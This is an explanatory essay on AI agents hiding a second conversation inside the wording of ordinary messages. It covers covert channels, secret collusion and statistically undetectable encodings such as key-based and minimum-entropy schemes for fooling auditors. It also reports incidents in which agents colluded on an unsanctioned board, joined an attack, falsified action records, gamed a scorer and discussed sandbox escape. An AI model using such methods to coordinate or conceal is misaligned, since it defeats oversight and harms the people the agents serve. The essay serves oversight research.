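# Hidden conversations inside ordinary dialogue between two AI agents

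## The prisoners' problem and how AI agents exchange text

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a task for someone, with its own instructions and memory and often tools such as a web browser or an email account. Two agents mostly coordinate by sending each other ordinary text, which the people responsible for them can read. A hidden conversation is a second exchange, encoded in the wording of that text, that only the two agents can read. For example, while two agents are settling a delivery date, one might answer the other's hidden question by writing "Tuesday works" rather than "Tuesday is fine".

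Steganography is the practice of hiding the existence of a message. Encryption hides only the content, so anyone who intercepts an encrypted message knows that somebody has a secret. That knowledge can do enough damage by itself. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* gives the example of enciphered messages passing between a soldier and a hostile government. Steganography is ancient, and a message hidden under the wax of a writing tablet warned the Greeks of Xerxes' intentions. Its open scientific study began only in 1983, with a story about a prison.

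### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described two accomplices who have been arrested and are about to be locked in widely separated cells. They will be able to communicate only through messages carried by trustees who work for the warden. The warden has good reason to expect an escape plan, but he allows the messages because he hopes to fool at least one prisoner with a forged or altered one. He insists on reading every message, and each must look innocuous. The prisoners accept these terms because they cannot coordinate without messages, so they must hide their escape plan in letters that the warden reads and approves. Simmons called this hidden means of communication a subliminal channel.

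Later authors usually simplify the story. In Anderson's version, the warden puts both prisoners in solitary confinement as soon as he sees anything encrypted. Anderson also states an assumption that the field takes from cryptography: the warden knows which method the prisoners use and lacks only their shared secret key. This standard is demanding but sensible, because a method that works only until somebody thinks to check for it will soon fail.

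The real problem behind the story concerned nuclear missiles. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. But the signatures had room for extra information, so one country's monitoring equipment might secretly send out the missiles' locations even as the other country watched.

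Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* quantifies how much hiding a message this way weakens authentication. If a message carries *r* bits of authentication, a forger has roughly one chance in 2^*r* of producing a fake that passes. The sender can use *l* of those bits for a hidden message, provided *l* is smaller than *r*, without changing the text the warden reads. This leaves *r* − *l* bits of authentication. With *r* = 20 and *l* = 5, a forger's chance of success rises from about one in a million to about one in 33,000.

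In the AI version of the story, the two prisoners are agents, the letters are the transcript (the full record of the messages the agents sent each other), and the warden is an auditor, the human or machine that checks their communication. *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, a recorded talk, describes this setup with several agents that receive a joint task and have to communicate transparently so that an overseer can monitor the conversation. According to the talk, sharing information tends to make a task easier, so agents that pursue the task in ways nobody wanted may have an incentive to pass on information they are supposed to keep private.

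The analogy is imperfect. Simmons's prisoners knew each other before their arrest and could have agreed on a key, whereas two agents from different companies may never have communicated before. The warden also loses little by stopping the letters, but the people who run agents want them to converse because that is how the work gets done.

### The bill that leaks

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses that last difficulty. It considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, which Lampson calls the service, and has to give it confidential data. The confinement problem is how to make sure the service cannot pass that data on to the program's owner. Lampson points out that a customer can use a service's wrong results as evidence to demand restitution, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

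Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are crude, such as the service writing the data into one of its owner's files or sending the owner a message. A subtler leak uses the customer's bill, because the service decides what is on it and the owner must get a copy. Suppose a fair price is about $412. The service could charge solvent customers $412.07 and insolvent ones $412.61. The owner would then learn which customers are solvent, while a customer who inspected the bill would see a plausible price. Lampson estimated that suitable restrictions on the form of bills could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes further measures.

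His own solution is to let the customer work out the bill and the owner accept or refuse it, as companies do with purchase orders. This is neat but not always possible. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) describes a case where the billing routine sits inside a complicated proprietary program, and the customer can check only that the amount is roughly right. This check only limits how many bits can leak, and Schroeder de Witt argues that such a limit may protect very little against agents who choose what to leak.

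Lampson classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel, one that exists to carry information but that a program can misuse. He reserved "covert" for channels that nobody meant for communication, such as a program's effect on how fast the rest of the computer runs. Later writers, including Schroeder de Witt, also call the bill a covert channel, but the older distinction is useful here because a dialogue between two agents is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. Closing that channel would stop the leak, much as Lampson's rule of "total isolation", which forbids the program from calling any other program, would stop every leak. Lampson dismissed that rule as impractical.

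### How a model chooses its words

The service can hide information in only a few digits of a bill. Text has room for much more because of how language models produce it.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in current models. At each step the model takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a customer's agent asks whether delivery on Tuesday is possible. The supplier's model might give the opening "Yes" a probability of 1/2, "Sure" 1/4, and "Certainly" and "Absolutely" 1/8 each. (A real model would also spread a little probability over thousands of other tokens.) If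 the supplier ran the model again, the reply might well begin with a different word but mean the same thing. Operators can reduce the randomness, even to the point where the software always takes the most probable token, but the other openings would still be equally acceptable.

Anderson treats texts with the same meaning as one equivalence class, and gives "can" and "is able" as an example of a harmless swap. A message with ten places where either of two wordings would do has 2^10, or 1,024, versions, and a reader who cares only about the delivery has no reason to prefer any of them.

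Entropy puts a number on this freedom. It measures, in bits, how unpredictable a choice is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ).

For a fair coin, both probabilities are 1/2 and the logarithm of 1/2 to base 2 is −1, so the entropy is 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has a lower entropy, about 0.47 bits, because a person who always guesses heads will usually be right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The supplier's choice among four openings has an entropy of 1.75 bits.

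If an agent would normally toss a fair coin to choose between two greetings, it can instead pick the greeting on purpose and send one bit to a partner who knows what to look for. A greeting that never varies carries nothing. Anderson puts the hidden capacity of a whole message at no more than *H*(*E*) − *H*(*M*), where *H*(*M*) is the entropy of what the sender may legitimately report and *H*(*E*) is the entropy of the forms in which the sender may put it. For example, an agent with four equally likely answers and eight equally likely wordings for each has 32 possible texts, so *H*(*E*) is 5 bits. *H*(*M*) is 2 bits, which leaves at most 3 bits for a hidden message.

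This is only an upper limit. Whether a sender can use the spare room without disturbing the statistics of its text depends on how we formally define "undetectable". But the limit does explain why the format of a message matters. A field that holds only a delivery date has almost no spare room once the date is settled, while a friendly paragraph about why the parcel is late has a good deal.

### Agents that work for different people

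Many conversations between agents stay inside one company, and often on one computer. Conversations between agents at different companies are newer, and they arose because many of the errands people give their agents have to be completed with another business.

Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* gives the example of a customer who asks a personal agent, Atlas, to return a jacket. Atlas reads a file on the shop's website to learn how to reach the shop's own agent, asks that agent about a return, and has the customer sign in when the shop needs to see the order. Without such a protocol, the shop either blocks Atlas or lets it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer could do. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sierra, which makes customer-service agents,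 and Meta announced the protocol in October 2026 together with Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others.

Businesses have had a common standard for communication between their agents since April 2025, when Google announced the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A). Google handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, that June. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) explains that A2A was created because agents built on different frameworks could previously hand work to each other only after somebody had written custom code for that pair. Connecting 20 systems this way could require code for up to 190 pairs. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an agent using the standard publishes a card that lists what it can do. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which may contain text, files or structured data. It gets back either an answer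 or a task whose progress it can follow, and the agent doing the work can pause to ask for more information. Rijo's examples come from advertising, where a publisher's agent would answer proposals from an advertiser's agent. Those two parties are bargaining, so each has some reason to care what its agent tells the other.

It is hard to tell how common such exchanges are. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. But supporting the protocol takes less effort than using it. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, likes the protocol but describes its usage as low and says even the most advanced multi-agent work takes place on a single machine. Rijo's article reports that 5 out of 22 AI firms use it. The evidence for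 the newer protocol is similarly mixed. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, cites Sierra's claim that every Shopify store now publishes the necessary file. The post adds that the three stores its author checked on 17 November were publishing an older version, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot use.

People are already having their agents talk to each other, although the standards are not settled. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, reproduces a post from September by a man who had told his personal agent to ask his sister's agent for her Netflix code. Hylak worries about privacy. When an agent looks up its user's emails in a database, a rule that the agent cannot change restricts the search to that user's records, but when another agent asks it for something in conversation, privacy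 depends largely on what the agent decides to say.

Anyone checking such a conversation has to rely heavily on the transcript. A2A treats agents as opaque to each other, so an agent sees what its partner sends back but not its partner's reasoning, memory or tools. Companies have good commercial reasons to want this, and the Linux Foundation presents coordination without shared internal memory as an advantage. An operator can log everything its own agent does and, if it runs the model itself, can also look inside the model. For the other company's agent, it has only the messages and whatever that agent visibly does afterwards. A2A's cards can carry a cryptographic signature that confirms an agent's identity, and under the Personal Agent Protocol the customer decides whether an agent may only view an account or also change it. These safeguards establish who is talking and what the agent may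 do to the account, but they don't restrict how agents word their messages.

### Passive and active auditors

An auditor's power depends heavily on whether it may interfere with the messages. A passive auditor only reads them and raises the alarm if something looks wrong. An active auditor may also change, restrict or block them. Anderson draws the line slightly differently, counting a censor who can only pass or stop whole messages as passive. In Simmons's original problem, the warden was active. He meant to forge and alter letters, so the prisoners would exchange messages only if they could authenticate them.

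Anderson gives an example from the American post office in the Second World War, where censors deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches in the mail, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the original wording carried a hidden message.

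The censor could spoil the message without knowing what "dead" stood for, or whether it stood for anything, which is the main attraction of active auditing. Anderson argues that an active warden can shut a hidden channel completely if he understands the communication at least as well as the prisoners do and can separate the hidden part cleanly from the visible part, because he can then replace the hidden part with noise. If the two parts can't be separated cleanly, he may only be able to slow the channel down. Rewording can also cause problems for honest correspondents. A program that paraphrases messages between two companies' agents might well treat "delivery by Tuesday" and "delivery on Tuesday" as the same, although they are different obligations in a contract.

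## What counts as a hidden conversation

Two agents can keep something from an auditor in many ways, and most of those ways leave the wording of their dialogue alone. A text carries a hidden message only if it meets four conditions:

1. The text does a real job for the visible task.
2. Its wording depends on something the sender is not openly saying.
3. The receiver recovers that information and uses it.
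4. A reader who lacks the key or the convention does not notice.

A key is a secret random string that the sender and receiver share. A convention is a shared understanding of what a wording signals, and it needs no key. Suppose a buyer has told its agent not to reveal that the buyer would pay more than $10,000. The buyer's agent and the supplier's agent have a convention that "Tuesday works" means the buyer's limit is above $10,000 and "Tuesday is fine" means it is below. The buyer's agent writes "Tuesday works", so the supplier's agent refuses to lower its price. Anyone reading the transcript sees only a delivery date and a refusal to lower the price.

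Both wordings settle the date, so an agent would have a reason to send the message even without the convention. Without one, agents would have no reason to send a string of random letters, and two procurement agents would have no reason to chat at length about the weather.

A message's wording depends on a secret if the agent would have worded it differently had the secret been different. If an experimenter reran the buyer's agent and changed only the buyer's limit, the reply would switch from "Tuesday works" to "Tuesday is fine". An honest agent's reply might also change from run to run, but the changes would be unrelated to the limit. Nobody can tell the two agents apart from a single message, because an honest agent might also write "Tuesday works".

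Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, express the receiver's part mathematically. The mutual information *I*(*m*; *m̂*) between the hidden message *m* and the receiver's estimate *m̂* must be greater than zero. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about one quantity from knowing another. If the buyer's limit is equally likely to be above or below $10,000, a receiver that always reads the signal correctly gains 1 bit. A receiver that gets it wrong one time in ten gains about 0.53 bits, which is 1 minus 0.47, the entropy of a bent coin that lands heads one time in ten. A receiver that is right only half the time gains nothing.

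A stricter definition also requires the receiver to use the information. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, give a good reason for considering use, which is that senders generally hide messages to achieve something, as Simmons's prisoners did when they planned their escape. But this definition is awkward when the receiver stores a message to use next month, because the message doesn't count until then.

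Whether a hidden conversation is noticed depends on the reader. A manager who skims a log may miss a pattern that a program can easily detect by counting how often each wording appears. Motwani and colleagues distinguish monitors that can only read messages from monitors that can inspect the agents' internal states. For everyday purposes, a conversation can reasonably count as hidden if a competent auditor who understands the task but not the code would miss it after reading the whole transcript. Statistical undetectability is a much stricter standard, requiring that no test of the text do better than guessing.

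None of the four conditions requires intent. Motwani and colleagues argue that agents may start to collude secretly without any "intent" to deceive, simply because training rewarded them for a badly specified objective. Leaving intent out also makes the definition easier to apply, since an experimenter can check whether wording varies with a secret without first determining what a language model intends.

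### What a reply adds

In a hidden conversation, both agents send hidden messages, and at least some of these messages respond to earlier hidden ones. Each agent therefore has to write and read hidden messages. Its visible replies also have to make sense as answers to the other agent's visible messages.

Asking questions can greatly reduce the amount of hidden text the agents need. Suppose the buyer's agent wants to know whether a particular one of the supplier's 16 customers is behind on its payments. If hidden messages can only go from supplier to buyer, the supplier's agent doesn't know which customer matters and has to report on all 16, at one bit each. If the buyer's agent can ask, it needs 4 bits to name the customer and the supplier's agent needs 1 bit to answer, for a total of 5 bits instead of 16. With 1,024 customers, the total would be 11 bits instead of 1,024.

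Replies also let the agents make agreements. Without a reply, a sender cannot tell whether its partner understood, which matters if both have to act together. Motwani and colleagues discuss this in terms of common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They cite Halpern and Moses's result linking perfectly simultaneous action to common knowledge. In practice, weaker forms are often enough, such as being fairly confident that the other agent has understood, which a hidden acknowledgement can provide.

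A longer conversation also gives the auditor more evidence. Each turn adds a sample of the agents' wording and another point where one of them may change its behaviour for no visible reason.

### Encryption, private channels, watermarks and leaks

An encrypted message is conspicuous, and its scrambled text has no apparent ordinary purpose. It isn't necessarily a problem for oversight either. Motwani and colleagues allow agents in their model to encrypt messages as long as the monitor can decrypt them, which is how a company might protect its agents' messages from outsiders while still reading them. Anwar and colleagues instead count a message as steganographic if it helps its receiver more than it helps an equally able agent that doesn't know the code. An openly encrypted message could easily meet that definition, so the definition must also require that the message go unnoticed.

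Agents that leave the monitored dialogue to talk elsewhere are using a private channel. This channel has no cover text, and an auditor who finds it may be able to read everything on it. In early 2026, screenshots circulated of agents discussing private communication on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher had linked two of the most viral screenshots to humans. It suggested that the rest arose because models learn from sites such as Reddit, where people constantly ask to move to private messages. Whatever the cause, an agent that publicly proposes a private chat is not hiding the proposal.

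Watermarks are a closer match. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that an operator adds to a model's word choices so that a detector with the right key can recognise the model's text. The text does its normal job, its wording depends on the key, and ordinary readers notice nothing. But the pattern doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so it carries no information about the buyer's limit, and the person who checks for it is usually on the auditor's side. If two agents learned to recognise each other's watermarks and bargained less hard with copies of themselves, the watermark would act as a hidden message.

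Text can also leak information by accident. An agent with a tight deadline may write short, hurried replies even when instructed to keep the deadline secret. *When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls* (Pinheiro, 2026) gives a physical example from 1985, when Wim van Eck showed that an outsider could reconstruct the contents of a computer display from its unintended electromagnetic emissions. An accidental leak has no receiver until somebody notices it, and any attentive reader could use a hurried tone as a clue.

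The harder case is a clue that only the other agent can interpret, perhaps because both agents run on the same model and associate the same phrases with the same situations. If the other agent acts on the clue, all four conditions hold even though neither agent planned anything. Their similar training accidentally gave them a convention. It seems right to count this as a hidden message, because the buyer loses just as much money.

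### Subliminal learning

Models can also pass on traits through data that looks unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and kept only correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a "student" that started from the same model as the teacher on these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

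Worse traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained another teacher on insecure code, which made it misbehave in many other areas. They removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, from the sequences it wrote. The student trained on what was left gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the control models.

These number sequences resemble hidden messages in that they answer the teacher's prompt, reflect something the teacher never mentions, and look ordinary to a human reader. But the student doesn't read a message out of them. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data into a model's prompt instead of training on it, the model's preference for the target animal didn't increase. The effect of training also largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

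A theorem by Cloud and colleagues makes the difference clearer. It starts with two identical copies of a neural network. One copy, the teacher, takes a small training step that reduces its error on some task. The other, the student, is then trained to imitate the teacher's outputs on any data at all. The theorem shows that the student's weights will move in a direction that has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's step, so the student never moves away from the teacher and, except in a vanishingly rare case, gets better at the teacher's task too. A student that imitates the teacher on numbers therefore also picks up whatever else the teacher has learned.

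Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Cloud and colleagues consider it a general property of neural networks and also found it in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Either way, the effect requires training, and two agents in a conversation normally just read each other's messages. The risk would arise if a company later used the transcript to train its next model.

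### The message board and the public wiki

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a software repository they all used. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there within about five days. Around 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

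The board that Santos Paulo (2026) describes as secret in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* was unsanctioned, but its messages were not disguised as anything else. METR reproduces one in which an agent asks another about its research in awkward but readable English, with capitalized words joined by underscores, such as "CAN_YOU_SHARE_DETAILS". Agents that found the board could join in without learning a code, and they developed plain commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared resources.

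The agents didn't need to disguise their messages because nobody was reading the board. OpenAI's technical report traces their unexpected use of the repository back to May. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had broken into another company until Hugging Face disclosed it. Once investigators had the messages, their main difficulty was the volume. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

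The incident did involve some concealment. METR found falsified records of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But those agents were hiding actions rather than conversations, mostly in small tests of the technique, and the reasoning METR saw was about fooling an automated scorer, not people.

A second exchange took place where anyone could read it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. The agents used some of the posts to share test answers.

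### Slang that nobody disguised

The company Emergence runs simulated towns in which agents live and work together for long periods. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergence World* that the simulations run this long because most tests of agents resemble short exams, whereas real deployments may last weeks or months. In a later round of the experiment, which Emergence reported in September 2026, the agents began to develop their own expressions.

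Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's models called independent reviewers "cold hands", and that agents running on DeepSeek's called a maker of tools for other agents a "forge-smith". Agents running on Mistral's models used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn one another that past behaviour would affect how others judged them. Some sentences are hard to understand even with a glossary, such as a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted".

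A hidden message has to pass as ordinary text, and no auditor would take the line about the valve for ordinary text. The agents seem to have used their expressions to say what they meant more briefly or colourfully. Such a case is easily reported as one of secrecy, as in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). But Baronchelli, who has studied such conventions for two decades, points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that nobody has shown these agents to be hiding their conversations deliberately. Emergence ran each simulated world only once, so it is unclear how reliably such slang appears.

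Slang can still prevent an auditor from understanding what agents are saying. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) cites a remark by Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, that being able to observe agents is not the same as understanding them. An auditor who sees baffling slang knows that something needs explaining and can look for other uses of the phrase or ask the agents to write plainly. In a hidden conversation, the auditor sees nothing that seems to need explaining. Slang could also hide a conversation if agents gave a private meaning to a phrase that outsiders find normal, and such conventions may arise through repeated interaction.

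### A timing signal and o3's strange wording

In October 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment in which two agents signalled to each other through hardware timing. They used no cover dialogue, so the signalling was a covert channel in Lampson's original sense. Pinheiro also describes this experiment.

The strange wording of OpenAI's o3 model is harder to classify. Like other reasoning models, o3 writes working notes, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a very oddly worded passage from these notes and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt to encode reasoning, which means writing notes that the model can use but a monitor cannot understand. Even if o3 was encoding its reasoning, the passage would not be part of a hidden conversation, because o3 was writing for itself and human readers noticed the odd wording straight away.

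Odd text can be a harmless by-product of training, as Anwar and colleagues note, and text with a hidden message can look entirely normal. An auditor who flags whatever looks strange will therefore raise false alarms over passages like o3's and miss messages hidden in ordinary phrases like "Tuesday works". Normal reasoning also varies so much between models that a baseline from one may not suit another.

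### Secret collusion

Hidden conversations matter most when agents use them against the people they work for. Motwani and colleagues define collusion as agents coordinating in ways that depart from the designer's intended rules and so compromise the system's objectives. In secret collusion, the agents use steganography to hide this coordination in messages that look innocuous.

They also give a simple model of why an agent might collude secretly. An agent's total score *J* is the sum of *g*, its success at the main goal, and *h*, which reflects conditions such as not committing fraud. Collusion raises *g*, and getting caught lowers *h*. Suppose honest work scores 10, collusion raises this to 14, and getting caught subtracts 6. Open colluders then score 8 and secret colluders 14.

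Motwani and colleagues conclude that secret collusion always scores highest and open collusion lowest. The first part follows from their assumptions, but the second also requires the penalty to exceed the gain. With a penalty of 3, open colluders would score 11 and honest agents would score lowest. In their model, a hidden channel also works as well as an open one, and nobody ever detects it. Both assumptions favour secrecy, the first because hidden messages are usually shorter and easier to misread than open ones.

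Secret collusion can happen without a hidden conversation between two agents. Motwani and colleagues illustrate it with a single agent that slips confidential investment information to a human user. One hidden message from one agent to another could also be enough. Many people use the term more broadly, for any agents that work together against the interests of those they serve and hide it from oversight. Secret collusion in this broader sense can happen without any messages. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to collude without any explicit means of communication. The agents on OpenAI's message board colluded on a very large scale, but they used no steganography, so this was not secret collusion under the narrow definition.

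A hidden conversation can also happen without collusion. Two agents might hide a conversation from a government censor because the people they both serve asked them to. Researchers create a similar situation when they prompt or train models to pass hidden messages, as in several experiments that Anwar and colleagues review. These experiments can show that a model is able to hide a message, but they reveal little about whether agents would do so against their owners' wishes, because the models are following instructions.

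## When a hidden message leaves no statistical trace

An auditor who has only the text can't tell from a single message whether it hides another, so they must test whether each wording appears as often as it would in honest agents' messages. If the frequencies match exactly, over whole conversations as well as single messages, no statistical test can do better than guessing. Undetectability is therefore a property of probability distributions rather than of any one text.

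### A hidden bit that looks like a coin toss

Suppose honest agents write "Tuesday works" half the time and "Tuesday is fine" the other half. Buyers' agents using the convention from the earlier example write "Tuesday works" whenever their buyer would pay more than $10,000. If 90% of buyers would, 90% of these agents' confirmations read "Tuesday works", and an auditor can find the imbalance by counting.

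A secret key removes the imbalance. Suppose the two agents share a random key bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender now writes "Tuesday works" if the hidden bit equals the key bit and "Tuesday is fine" if it doesn't.

| Buyer's limit | Hidden bit | Key bit | Wording sent | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10,000 | 1 | 1 | "Tuesday works" | 45% |
| Above $10,000 | 1 | 0 | "Tuesday is fine" | 45% |
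| Below $10,000 | 0 | 1 | "Tuesday is fine" | 5% |
| Below $10,000 | 0 | 0 | "Tuesday works" | 5% |

Each wording now appears 50% of the time, so the choice looks like a fair coin flip to the auditor. Knowing the method doesn't help, because the wording reveals nothing about the limit without the key bit. The supplier's agent has the key bit, so it can recover the hidden bit. If its key bit is 1 and it reads "Tuesday is fine", the hidden bit must be 0.

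Cryptographers call this a one-time pad, and each key bit can safely be used only once. If the agents reused one key bit for 20 messages about the same buyer, all 20 wordings would match. An honest agent choosing each wording by a fair coin toss would produce 20 matching wordings about once in 500,000 attempts.

### Measuring the trace

Few real choices are this evenly balanced, and a sender may imitate honest text imperfectly. In work from 1998 and 2004, Christian Cachin, a cryptographer at the University of Bern, measured the mismatch with relative entropy. If honest text has the distribution *P*, with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and message-carrying text has the distribution *Q*, with probabilities *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, the relative entropy is

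*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = *p*₁ log₂(*p*₁/*q*₁) + … + *p*ₙ log₂(*p*ₙ/*q*ₙ).

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Under Cachin's definition, a scheme is ε-secure if *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is at most a small number ε, and perfectly secure if *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is zero.

This quantity limits how well any detector can do (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023, *Information Forensics and Security*). For instance, an auditor who never accuses an honest agent must miss at least a fraction 2^−ε of the senders. If ε is 0.1 bits, the auditor catches at most 7% of them.

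### How 20 messages expose a careless sender

Now suppose honest agents write "Tuesday works" 80% of the time and "Tuesday is fine" 20% of the time, but the sender still uses the coin-toss method, which splits them 50/50. The sender writes "Tuesday is fine" 2.5 times as often as an honest agent does (0.5/0.2), so each use gives the auditor log₂(2.5), or about 1.32 bits, of evidence that the agent is hiding something. It writes "Tuesday works" only 0.625 times as often (0.5/0.8), so each use gives about 0.68 bits of evidence that the agent isn't. The sender uses both equally often, so an average message gives (1.32 − 0.68)/2, or about 0.32 bits, of evidence against it.

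Twenty messages therefore yield about 6.44 bits, which multiplies the odds by 2^6.44, or roughly 87. An auditor who began with even odds would now put the odds at 87 to 1 that the agent is hiding something. An auditor who began by thinking that one agent in 1,000 does this would still put the odds at more than 11 to 1 that the agent is honest.

The auditor can also be wrong by chance. If it accuses every agent that writes "Tuesday is fine" at least seven times in 20 messages, it will catch about 94% of such senders but also accuse about 9% of honest agents.

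The 0.32 bits is *D*(*Q*‖*P*), with the distributions in the opposite order from Cachin's. His *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is 0.28 bits here and measures the average evidence of innocence provided by an honest agent's message. The two numbers differ because relative entropy isn't symmetric.

The sender could hide a bit in only one message out of ten and write normally otherwise. Its wordings would then split 77/23, and each message would give the auditor about 0.004 bits of evidence, roughly an eightieth as much as before, while the hidden traffic would fall only to a tenth. But the evidence still adds up over many messages. Barni and colleagues describe a general result, the square root law, for senders who cannot imitate honest text exactly. To avoid almost certain detection, such a sender must keep the total amount it hides proportional to the square root of the number of messages. It can hide only twice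 as much in four times as many messages, so its hidden rate must keep falling as the exchange continues.

### The ceiling on hidden content

A sender that matches the honest frequencies exactly escapes the square root law, but it can't hide a full bit in an 80/20 choice. The receiver learns about the hidden message only by seeing which wording arrives, and seeing it cannot remove more uncertainty than there was beforehand. If *M* is the hidden message, *S* the text and *K* the key, then

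*I*(*M*; *S* | *K*) ≤ *H*(*S*) = *H*(*P*),

where the last step holds because a perfectly secure sender's text has the same distribution as honest text. The ceiling is thus the entropy of honest text. For the 80/20 choice it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. For a fixed reply it is zero.

The careless sender put a full bit into each message, which is 0.28 bits over the ceiling and equal to *D*(*P*‖*Q*). The two figures are always equal when a sender makes all the wordings equally likely, so the sender here could not have gained the extra capacity without leaving a detectable trace.

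The ceiling applies to the conversation as a whole, and adding up the choices one at a time can badly overstate it. Suppose an honest agent tosses a fair coin at the start to pick one of the two wordings, then sticks with it. Each message on its own has 1 bit of entropy, but ten messages together still have only 1 bit. A sender that tossed a new coin for each message would pass any test of a single message, but it would use the same wording in all ten, as the honest agent always does, in only about 1 in 512 conversations. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, gives a similar example from computer networks, where each packet normally has a sequence number one higher than the last. A sender that transmitted only odd-numbered packets would quickly make a warden suspicious.

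Current chat models leave less room for hidden messages than the size of their vocabulary suggests. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the effective number of choices a model has at each step, which is another way of expressing entropy. It reports that alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, typically cuts this number by a factor of two to five. At the start of a reply, the number can fall from 12 to 1.2, which lowers the ceiling on hidden information from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. A 100-token message with 0.26 bits per token throughout could still hide up to 26 bits, enough to identify one item in a list of 67 million.

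Some choices that look open are too predictable to hide much information. A number between 1 and 30 could in principle carry 4.9 bits. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, found that instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of models measured. In some cases the tuned model almost always gave the same number. An agent that hid a message in such a "random" number would be noticeable immediately.

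### What minimum-entropy coupling proved

In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) used two theorems to show what a sender must do to leave no statistical trace and still convey as much as possible.

Both theorems concern couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a table of joint probabilities whose row totals form one distribution and whose column totals form the other. Here, one distribution describes the hidden message, encrypted into random-looking bits, and the other describes honest text. The table below shows two couplings of one hidden bit with the 80/20 choice.

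| Coupling | 0, "works" | 0, "is fine" | 1, "works" | 1, "is fine" | Joint entropy | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording unrelated to the bit | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 1.72 bits | 0 bits |
| Minimum-entropy coupling | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits | 0.24 bits |

In both rows, "works" still appears 80% of the time, so an auditor who doesn't know the hidden bit sees nothing unusual. The first theorem generalises this by showing that a method of hiding messages is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a coupling. The proof is short because perfect security requires only that the totals match the honest frequencies, as they do in any coupling.

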